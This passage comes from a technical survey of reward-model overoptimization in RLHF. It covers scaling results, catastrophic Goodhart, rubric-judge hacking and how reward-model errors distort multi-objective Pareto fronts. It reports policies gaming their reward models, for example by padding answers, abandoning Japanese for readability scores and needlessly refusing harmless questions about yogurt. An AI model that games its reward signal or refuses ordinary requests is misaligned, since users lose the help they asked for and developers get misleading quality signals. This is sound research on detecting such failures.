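Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of such retraining by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Covering a total distance d in k equal rounds then adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. In the worked example, two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score at d = 5 from 0.98 to 2.71. Because of the logarithm, each further round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

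Bai and colleagues also found that a policy can be overoptimized on one objective and undertrained on another. An early version of their assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Its harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, but its helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. Bai and colleagues think harmlessness was easier to learn because a flat refusal scores very well. The two ends of a Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore be inflated by different amounts, even after equally long training.

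### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the basis of MODPO, doesn't use a reward model to score new responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall from overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

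As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rates rose and then declined. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, whereas the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters. A likely reason is that a model trained with DPO also acts as its own reward model, with an implied reward of β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) for a response, so a smaller model is also a weaker reward model.

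The comparisons only loosely determine this implied reward. They raise the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, but put few limits on responses outside these pairs, so probability can shift towards those. Length is one shortcut that models learn in this way, and smaller models relied on it more. But penalizing length did not stop the decline, so other shortcuts must be involved.

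Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but cannot confirm the formula's logarithmic term. The accuracy of the implied reward on comparison pairs was almost unrelated to a model's win rate. A MODPO front could therefore come from models that classify their preference data well but write worse responses than they did earlier in training.

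### When a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that whether a KL penalty limits the damage from a reward model's errors depends on how extreme those errors can be.

Their results depend on whether the error has a light or heavy tail. An error X has a heavy tail if the probability of X exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Huge errors are still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

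Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model except that, once in every 1,000 prompts, it gives a response scoring about 1,000. This adds about one point to its average score. If the reference model reaches such scores with probability 1/1,000³, or one in a billion, as it might with a heavy-tailed score distribution, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01. If the probability is e^(−1,000), which is typical of a lighter tail, the divergence is about 1. If the policy instead gives a response scoring about 1,000,000 once in every million prompts, the average gain is the same, but the divergence falls almost to zero with the heavy tail and stays near 1 with the lighter one.

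Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When the errors in the score are heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, such a policy can score this high without being any more useful than the reference model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit rules these policies out.

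A reassuring theorem also covers the case where value and error are independent, both have light tails, and value has no upper limit. In that case, gradually weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy rise without bound.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies. The larger model's scores on text from a chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart was therefore not a practical danger for these reward models.

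The remaining condition is that the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it. The reward model that favours length does so because both its error and the true value depend on length. Ordinary overoptimization can happen without extreme scores, so light tails don't protect against it.

### Do stronger reward models change the pattern?

In measurements from 2026, larger and newer models show the same rise and fall when the training judge is weak. A better judge delays the fall, and in some runs it does not occur before training ends.

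Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the highest achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons M. In their theoretical model, the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true values, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the model assumes that they carry no information about any others. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly log(pM), more optimization cannot help and may do harm.

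Real reward models do generalize to other responses, so the formula needed an experimental test. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The peak gold score grew in line with √(log M), which explained 99% of its variation for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Under either of the better fits, adding data gives little protection against overoptimization. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical limit by 37%.

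Better accuracy on a test set does not guarantee a better training signal either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better, some after reasoning and others directly. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, stood in for readers. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct-answer judges did at every size, but policies trained with the direct-answer judges reached higher peak gold scores in seven of eight matched comparisons.

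With a reasoning judge of four billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, which is based on pairwise wins, and fell to 501 by step 460. An untrained, much less accurate version of the same judge had produced a policy rated 542 by that step. The drop is a clear case of overoptimization, but reasoning itself may not have caused it, because the reasoning and direct-answer judges were also trained by different methods. A follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Larger direct-answer judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

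Two other experiments replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language-model judge marks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to eight billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses on separate benchmarks. On medical questions, the scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores rose to 72%. On science questions, Claude's scores fell by more than 21 points from their peak.

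A gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of exploitation, since one judge may be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness cannot make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Yang, Guo and colleagues concede that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy changes, but they found that the policy's outputs had become more uniform and template-like, which fits exploitation of the reward model better than a change in the gold judge's errors.

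In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong training judge. They looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint, and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On an external medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Both rubric papers come from Scale AI and use the same weak judge and rubric collection, so their findings are not fully independent.

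For published fronts, many of which rely on small, older scorers, the weak judge is the more relevant case.

The reward was unreliable even with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalized mistakes or padding. A judge could therefore apply the rubrics correctly and still reward worse answers, and a held-out judge using the same rubrics would have shown the same gain.

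## How do errors in several reward models change a front's shape?

Between the ends of a front, training optimizes the policy against two or more reward models at once, and the plotted scores depend on whether those models make the same mistakes. A small mathematical model can show the effect. It assumes normal distributions and errors unrelated to quality, so its numbers illustrate the mechanism but are little guide to the size of the distortion in any published front.

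### From errors to positions on the plot

For a given prompt, each response that the reference model might write has a true score gᵢ on objective i. The reward model for that objective scores it as rᵢ = gᵢ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent of the true scores. Training with weights w₁ and w₂ uses the combined score s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. As with a single reward, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(s/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

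Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how this reweighting changes the average of any quantity h:

change in the average of h = Cov(h, exp(s/β)) / average of exp(s/β)

The covariance and the average on the right are taken over the reference model's responses. Covariance is positive if high values of one quantity tend to go with high values of the other, and negative if they tend to go with low ones. Because h can be a training reward model's score, another scorer's score or the true score, the same formula gives both the reported front and the true one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same identity to study why training can make a model more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

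The formula becomes much simpler with normal distributions. Suppose s has mean 0 and variance v, so its density is proportional to exp(−s²/2v). Multiplying this by exp(s/β) and completing the square gives a constant times exp(−(s − v/β)²/2v), the same bell curve shifted up by v/β. Any other score h equals s times Cov(h, s)/v, plus a remainder that is independent of s, so training does not change the remainder. The mean of h therefore shifts by (Cov(h, s)/v) × (v/β) = Cov(h, s)/β.

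Writing w for the list of weights and Cov(r, r) for the table of variances and covariances of the reported scores, we get

reported gains = Cov(r, r)w / β

true gains = Cov(g, r)w / β

KL divergence = w′Cov(r, r)w / (2β²)

where w′Cov(r, r)w is just the variance v of the combined score. Because the errors are independent of the true scores, Cov(g, r) equals Cov(g, g), and the reported gains exceed the true ones by Cov(e, e)w / β.

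The true gains do not depend on the errors, so at a given β, training on the flawed scores produces the same true front as training on perfect ones. The errors inflate the plotted scores and use up KL divergence. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) explains why with a formula that splits the reward into true quality and a spurious feature. The spurious feature multiplies the probability of responses at each quality level by an extra factor. If the feature is equally common at every level, the factor cancels out. If it is more common among poor responses, weakening the penalty can shift probability towards them.

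The formulas describe the best attainable policy, and real training falls short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated this limit for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n sampling came close to it, while the best runs from a large hyperparameter search stayed well below it at every KL divergence tested. Those runs used PPO, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which samples several responses to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely). I expect the distortions below to have the same direction in real training runs, but not exactly the same size.

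### Shared errors hide a conflict, and opposed errors exaggerate one

Suppose β = 1 and both true scores have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.3, so that the objectives conflict mildly. Both errors also have a variance of 1. With all the weight on the first objective, training raises the first true score by 1 and lowers the second by 0.3. With equal weights, each true score rises by 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

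The reported gains depend on how the two errors vary together, as the table shows for three cases. The last two columns use a β chosen for each case so that the equal-weight policy has a KL divergence of 1, the same as the policy at the end of the front.

| Errors | Reported at the end | Reported at equal weights | KL divergence at equal weights | Reported at equal weights, KL 1 | True at equal weights, KL 1 |
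|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (2, −0.3) | 0.85 each | 0.425 | 1.30 each | 0.54 each |
| Shared, covariance +0.6 | (2, 0.3) | 1.15 each | 0.575 | 1.52 each | 0.46 each |
| Opposed, covariance −0.6 | (2, −0.9) | 0.55 each | 0.275 | 1.05 each | 0.67 each |

Independent errors make the reported gain at the end of the front twice the true gain, without changing the reported harm to the other objective. Shared errors turn that harm of 0.3 into an apparent gain of 0.3. Every policy on the reported front then seems to improve on the reference model on both objectives, and a reader would conclude that the objectives are compatible. Opposed errors make the harm look three times as large as it is. They can also make unrelated objectives appear to conflict. If the true scores were unrelated, the true front would end at (1, 0), but the plot would show it ending at (2, −0.6).

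Errors are opposed if, for example, a helpfulness reward model overrates a confident tone and a harmlessness reward model underrates it. As the weights on the two rewards change, the policy sounds more or less confident, and its scores move along a long front, part of which reflects only the change in tone.

The last two columns apply to comparisons at equal KL divergence. Shared errors now give the highest reported scores at equal weights and the lowest true scores. They make the combined score vary more, so more of the policy's KL divergence goes toward exploiting errors. Opposed errors partly cancel in the weighted sum, so more of the divergence goes toward real improvement, although the plot looks worse.

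Readers cannot tell which case applies from the reported scores alone, because the scores depend only on the sum of the true covariance and the error covariance. A true covariance of −0.3 with an error covariance of +0.6 gives the same plot as a true covariance of +0.3 with independent errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a developer can score the reference model's responses with both a candidate reward model and a more trusted scorer, then use the scores to estimate the true gain from training. This method requires a trusted scorer but no training run.

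Errors that reward models share are the more realistic worry. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies, from the earliest language models trained on human feedback up to 2026, in which reward models give longer responses higher scores regardless of content. Gao and colleagues also name correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models for one objective removes only the errors that differ between the models, so shared errors remain.

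Errors on the two axes can be strongly correlated when one judge scores both. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its coherence and consistency ratings correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings, probably because GPT-4 writes each rating after seeing the ones before it. A front plotted on two axes this correlated would show almost no trade-off, even if human ratings showed one. Later models may separate the criteria better.

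### Why the ends can fold back

At β = 1, the policy at the end of the front has a KL divergence of 1, but with independent errors the equal-weight policy has only 0.425. Averaging two scores that disagree produces a combined score with less spread, so the same penalty holds the policy closer to the reference model. A sweep that keeps β fixed therefore optimizes hardest at the ends. (It also makes the front in this model a straight line. Adjusting β to equalize the KL divergence makes it bulge outward.)

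In the model so far, this extra optimization does no harm, because true gains keep growing as β shrinks. That agrees with the theorem by Kwa and colleagues for independent, light-tailed errors, but not with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors that depend on true quality.

Such errors need not be biased. In an example adapted from theirs, true scores have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact except for mediocre responses, those with true scores between −1 and 1, where it adds errors that have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. Responses that it scores above 1 have an average true score of 0.74, but those it scores above 3 have an average of only 0.34, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors.

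The example with independent errors shows how a peak changes a front if we multiply each true gain by 1 − d/4, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and leave true losses unchanged. The gain at the end of the front becomes d(1 − d/4), which has the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. It peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4.

| β | Reported at the end | True at the end | Reported at equal weights | True at equal weights |
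|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −0.3) | (0.75, −0.3) | 0.85 each | 0.29 each |
| 0.5 | (4, −0.6) | (1.00, −0.6) | 1.70 each | 0.47 each |
| 0.33 | (6, −0.9) | (0.75, −0.9) | 2.55 each | 0.54 each |
| 0.25 | (8, −1.2) | (0.00, −1.2) | 3.40 each | 0.49 each |

Suppose an existing method uses β = 0.5, and a supposedly new one is the same algorithm with β = 0.25. All the reported gains double. For every policy on the old front, the new front has one that scores higher on both objectives, and the new front's hypervolume, measured from the reference model's scores, is four times as large. The two methods' true scores are almost the same at equal weights, but the old method is clearly better at the ends of the fronts, where its true gains are (1, −0.6) and the new method's are (0, −1.2).

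On true scores, the new method's front folds back on itself. As the weight on the first objective increases from 0.7 to 1, the reported score for that objective rises from 5.24 to 8, but its true score falls from 0.69 to 0, and the true score for the other objective falls too. A user who cared only about the first objective would do better with the policy trained at a weight of 0.7 than with the one trained at a weight of 1.

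The ends fold first here because the example makes true gains shrink with distance in the same proportion everywhere. If training instead lowered every true score by a quarter of the KL divergence, the equal-weight policy would peak first, at β = 0.61 compared with 0.5 for the ends, because it has less true gain to lose. Which part of a real front folds first therefore has to be measured. In either case, the method that trains further appears to win because reported scores keep rising.

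### One badly flawed scorer

With β back at 1 and the peak removed, raising the error variance of the first reward model from 1 to 4, while keeping the errors independent, moves the first end of the reported front from (2, −0.3) to (5, −0.3). Its true position is still (1, −0.3), and the other end of the front does not move. At equal weights, the reported gains are 2.35 and 0.85, and the true gains are 0.35 each. The larger error variance stretches the reported front along the first reward model's axis, and a paper that rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 would hide the stretch.

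The KL divergence at the flawed end rises from 1 to 2.5. If true quality peaks at some distance from the reference model, this end will reach the peak with weaker optimization than the other end.

A scorer with a wide spread also takes over the training signal. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove this for GRPO, which adds up a response's rewards and then measures how far the total lies above or below the group's average. In large groups, the correlation between reward i and this training signal is

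(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. In the example above, the correlation is 0.83 for the flawed scorer and 0.48 for the other. With equal error variances, both would be 0.65.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect in machine translation. They trained three language models of about three billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The two rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, a readability formula for Japanese text. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the trained models' translations with those from the untrained models.

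The trained Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English version of the source sentence, with a readability score of 0.99. Across the test set, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its output to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time.

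On a plot of the two rewards, this model would look like a legitimate choice for someone who values readability. The untrained model has a lower readability score, so it does not dominate this one. Neither does the model that Ichihara and colleagues trained with their own method, which scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability and won 68.8% of its comparisons. The failure should have been clear from the BLEURT score, but a drop of 0.05 looks small next to a readability gain of 0.23.

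The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each reward's deviation from the group average by that reward's standard deviation before adding them up. This gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence, whether or not they are equally accurate. The damage from ordinary GRPO also varied between models. Sarashina, a Japanese model, won 66.0% of its comparisons after ordinary GRPO training, even though its readability score had risen by 0.16 and its BLEURT score had fallen by 0.04. A stretched front therefore doesn't prove that the responses got worse, but it is a reason to look at them.

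### Turning points in an experiment with two rewards

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) report what they believe is the first study of overoptimization with composite rewards. They trained GPT-2 to write the next reply in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the wording of the generated reply matches the reply in the dataset, allowing for synonyms. The other came from a classifier that checks whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

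Human ratings were too expensive, so the experiment used an evaluation score that averages six automatic metrics. BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2 measure overlap with the dataset's reply, and the other three measure the diversity and length of the model's output. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose this score because it shows overoptimization on both rewards, and that they did not mean it to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show how turning points behave when they exist, but not how common they are or whether people would notice the decline.

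Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. They call the reward value at which the evaluation score peaks a proxy point.

To test whether the peak for one reward depends on the level of the other, they plotted the evaluation score against both rewards for all these runs and fitted a smooth surface. The surface was highest at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the peaks in the single-reward runs.

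A possible reason, based on the Gaussian model, is that training on METEOR alone also changes the intent score in proportion to the covariance between the two scores. A single-reward run therefore follows only one path across the plot, and the highest point on that path may not be the highest point overall.

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between rewards significantly affects where the turning points lie. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not compare pairs of rewards with different correlations. The surface is a degree-10 polynomial fitted to runs that each trained on one reward, and no run reached its peak. The next experiment provides better evidence, since policies trained towards the joint peak got higher evaluation scores than policies trained towards the two separate peaks.

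### Training up to the turning point

If a reward is only useful up to some value θᵢ, training should stop pushing it there. A fixed weighted sum cannot do this, because the rewards may reach their turning points at different times. Moskovitz and colleagues instead let the weights change during training. In their most successful version, called ξ-PPO, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference model while bringing every reward to its threshold:

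minimize the KL divergence, subject to average rᵢ = θᵢ for every i

Each reward has a multiplier as its weight. While the reward is below its threshold θᵢ, the multiplier grows, so training raises that reward more strongly. Above the threshold, the multiplier shrinks and can become negative; when it is negative, training lowers the reward. A variant called μ-PPO requires each reward to be at least θᵢ, so its multipliers never go below zero and a reward can exceed its threshold. All-PPO maximizes the rewards but tries to keep each below its threshold.

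Both ξ-PPO and μ-PPO reached higher evaluation scores than ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO. The two approaches had similar budgets, with ten preliminary runs to choose PPO's fixed weights and ten to find the thresholds. All-PPO did less well, probably because its training was unstable. μ-PPO overshot the intent threshold, which may explain why it finished behind ξ-PPO. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained three times as long, ξ-PPO also held its evaluation score better than PPO, whose weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

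In a test of the thresholds, setting both 10% lower made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower. Setting both 10% higher led training to push the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the evaluation score was worse. A policy that overshoots both thresholds dominates the best policy on a plot of METEOR against intent, yet has a lower evaluation score. The folded front of the worked example therefore also occurs in a real training run, although the evaluation score there comes from automatic metrics.

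Finding the thresholds takes many runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting them within a single run. Their method, NM-PPO, trains towards a pair of thresholds, checks the evaluation score, and uses the standard Nelder-Mead search procedure to pick the next pair. It did well with far less total computation, though one of the searches they show settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. NM-PPO also beat PPO when they added BLEU as a third reward, but that result is harder to interpret because BLEU is one of the six metrics in the evaluation score.

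All these methods need access to the true objective, or a stand-in for it, to find the thresholds. Here the same evaluation score was used to set the thresholds and evaluate the results, so it was not strictly held out. The fixed weights for PPO also came from a search, which makes the comparison between methods reasonably fair, but an improvement on this score could still be partly specific to it. The turning points might have been different with other metrics or human raters.

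The turning points can also vary from run to run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the constrained method as a baseline, with a single learned reward model, and locates the peak with a gold reward model. It repeats the search several times and keeps the most conservative threshold, which lowers the risk of overshooting but stops some runs early.

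Constraints with poorly chosen targets offer much less protection. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) combined a reward for correct answers with rewards that were easier to earn, such as one for brevity, in mathematics and programming tasks. They report that correctness fell substantially under constrained training, plain sums of the rewards, and methods that, like MO-GRPO, normalize each reward separately. Brevity was a legitimate goal and the scorer measured it accurately, so a front can mislead even when the scores on both axes are accurate.

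## How much of a front survives scoring by other reward models?

Reward model errors can extend a front without being visible in the training scores, so finding them requires a different scorer. The simplest check is to re-score the saved responses behind a front with held-out reward models for the same objectives. The responses stay the same, so any change in the front comes from the scorers. Re-scoring also takes little compute because it requires no training or new text.

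### The share of gain retained

Suppose that two methods, A and B, produce models with these average helpfulness scores:

| Scorer | Reference model's average | Reference model's standard deviation | A | B | A's lead | A's lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Held-out reward model | −2.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

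The share of gain retained is a method's advantage under a held-out reward model divided by its advantage under the training reward model, both on standardized scales. Here it is 0.5/1.0, or 50%. Dividing the raw advantages would give 2.0/0.8, or 250%, but only because the held-out model scores on a larger scale.

Standardizing a score means subtracting the reference model's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed with the same scorer on the same prompts. The reference model's responses are a good baseline because no method in the comparison has optimized them. Pooling the responses of all the trained models instead would let heavier exploitation improve the result, because a policy that had pushed its training scores very high would widen the pool's spread on that scorer. If the training standard deviation doubled to 1.6 and the held-out one stayed at 4, both leads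 would come to 0.5 and the share would be 100%.

A reward model's scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant. This constant cancels when two methods answer the same prompts, but it widens the spread of scores across prompts, by an amount that differs between reward models. It is safer to sample several responses to each prompt and measure how far their scores lie from that prompt's average. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reduced the problem by adding a small penalty during reward model training that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

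The normal-distribution model from the previous section gives an idea of what share to expect. When a policy trains on a reward r alone, the average of any other score h rises by Cov(h, r)/β, and the average of r rises by Var(r)/β. Dividing each gain by its own standard deviation and taking the ratio gives

share of gain retained = Cov(h, r) / (σₕσᵣ)

which is the correlation between the two scorers on the reference model's responses. (The advantage here is over the reference model.)

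If the true scores and each scorer's errors are independent and each have a variance of 1, the two scorers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, so a held-out reward model would show 50% of the gain. A perfect measure of the true objective would show 71%. The held-out model understates what survives because its own errors add noise to its scores. If the two scorers' errors have a covariance of 0.6, the held-out model shows 80% and overstates what survives. With identical errors, it shows 100%.

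A surviving share below 100% therefore doesn't prove that training has gone too far. Comparing the share with the correlation between the scorers before training is more informative. If the share is clearly lower than that correlation, training has probably led the policy to responses on which the scorers disagree more than they did before.

When hypervolume is measured from the reference model's scores, a front that keeps half of its gain on each of two axes keeps only a quarter of its hypervolume. The percentage of hypervolume a front keeps is therefore not the same as the percentage of gain it keeps on each axis.

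### Re-scoring the MAESTRO comparison

Lee and colleagues re-scored their comparison of MAESTRO with other methods, including MORLHF, Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and Bone Soups. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each model on a 70/30 mixture of the rewards before averaging the parameters. Every method started from LLaMA-2-7B and used the same training data. Training used two reward models built on GPT-2-large, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness.

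The table gives hypervolumes on BeaverTails prompts under the training scorers, with averages and standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humor–helpful |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 |

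MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by about 12% on the harmless–helpful pair, much more than the variation between seeds. But all five seeds use the same scorers, so the standard deviations do not include scorer error.

Lee and colleagues re-scored the harmless–helpful responses on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, replacing each training scorer with a public reward model that no method had trained on. The new harmlessness scorer was Nicholas Kluge Corrêa's Harmless-RewardModel. MAESTRO's front was still the outermost on both datasets, and the Rewards-in-Context front fell well inside the fronts of the methods that use reinforcement learning.

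This is useful evidence for MAESTRO, but a method can keep first place and still lose most of its lead. MAESTRO's front would still be the outermost even if 90% of its advantage had disappeared. In the normal-distribution model, if methods optimize the same reward to different degrees, any scorer that correlates positively with that reward, even weakly, ranks them in the same order as the reward does. The result does make it less likely that MAESTRO led only because it had trained far past the turning point, like the second method in the previous section's worked example. In that case, a sound held-out scorer should have put a competitor ahead somewhere.

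Lee and colleagues plot the re-scored fronts but don't report their hypervolumes. The hypervolumes would have been hard to compare anyway, because their reference point depends on the worst-scoring method. For example, if two methods score (3, 3) and (2, 2), their hypervolumes are 9 and 4 with a reference point at (0, 0). If a third method's collapse moves the reference point to (−3, −3), the hypervolumes become 36 and 25, and the first method's relative advantage over the second shrinks from 125% to 44% even though neither method's scores have changed.

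The collapse of Rewards-in-Context is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the method training a model to reproduce particular reward models' scores, which makes its behaviour depend on those reward models more than other methods' behaviour does. That would be surprising, because imitating existing responses gives a policy less room to exploit a scorer than reinforcement learning does. Lee and colleagues also write that Rewards-in-Context trains well under the original scorers, but with those scorers it had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on this pair.

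The front may also have fallen because of repetitive or nearly empty responses, which Gu and colleagues often found in Rewards-in-Context outputs. If Lee and colleagues' version produced similar text, and the held-out reward models penalized it more than the training ones did, the front would fall for reasons largely unrelated to fitting a particular scorer. Counting such responses in the saved outputs would test this explanation.

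Lee and colleagues tested their own method and chose the held-out scorers themselves. To their credit, they reported a flaw in the training reward model that spoils part of their own front. But they re-scored only the harmless–helpful pair, and MAESTRO's largest lead, 27% over Bone Soups, is on humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO's prompt describes humor as brief and casual, with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. This closely matches what the training classifier rewards, so the lead might be considerably smaller under a scorer with a different standard of humor.

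Another of Lee and colleagues' improvements needs a held-out test. MAESTRO's front moved outward when they weakened the KL penalty, which let the policy move further from the reference model. They argue that a single model serving every weighting needs a weaker penalty than a model devoted to one objective, and they concede that part of the gain may come from the larger KL budget. In the overoptimization experiments, moving further from the reference model raises training scores whether or not the responses improve.

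Another of their experiments, run for a different purpose, also scored a policy with a classifier that had not been used to train it. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed its prompt to ask for humor and helpfulness, and scored the responses on those two objectives. The policy still traced most of a front, and covered four to five times the range that the model before reinforcement learning covered with the same prompts. Optimization against the humor classifier cannot explain this. Response length might explain it, since the policy had already learned to move between short refusals and long answers, and the classifier favours short replies.

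### Refusing to talk about yogurt

On HH-RLHF, changing the scorer also changed the shape of the fronts. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly and the held-out one scored them poorly, so a response's score could change from positive to negative.

As the weight on harmlessness increases, the policies refuse more of these questions. The held-out harmlessness score falls because the refusals are unnecessary, and the helpfulness score falls because the questions go unanswered. The harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front therefore gets worse on both axes. The training scorers rate the policy at that end as the safest, but policies trained with more weight on helpfulness dominate it under the held-out scorers, so even a user who cared only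 about harmlessness should choose one of those. The front folds as it did in the previous section, here with learned reward models for the field's two most studied objectives.

MAESTRO's first place on HH-RLHF is weak evidence of how large its gain was. The flaw affected every method in the same direction, so MAESTRO stayed ahead even though half of its front became useless.

The training data may explain the flaw. *gpt2 large harmless reward model*, by Ray2333, describes the scorer as a GPT-2-large model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with an accuracy of 73.7% on test comparisons. Anthropic collected that part by asking people to provoke harmful answers, so a refusal was often the better of the two responses. Lee and colleagues used the model on prompts from the whole dataset, including ordinary questions from the helpfulness part. The scorer had probably learned that refusals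 are good without learning when they are needed, and test comparisons from the harmlessness part would not have exposed this. The companion model, described in Ray2333's *gpt2 large helpful reward model*, has the opposite gap because it was trained only on the helpfulness part, where its accuracy is 72.6%.

The problem does not arise on BeaverTails because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. Lee and colleagues therefore regard BeaverTails as the clean comparison. It is cleaner for ranking methods, but only because this fault cannot show up on its prompts.

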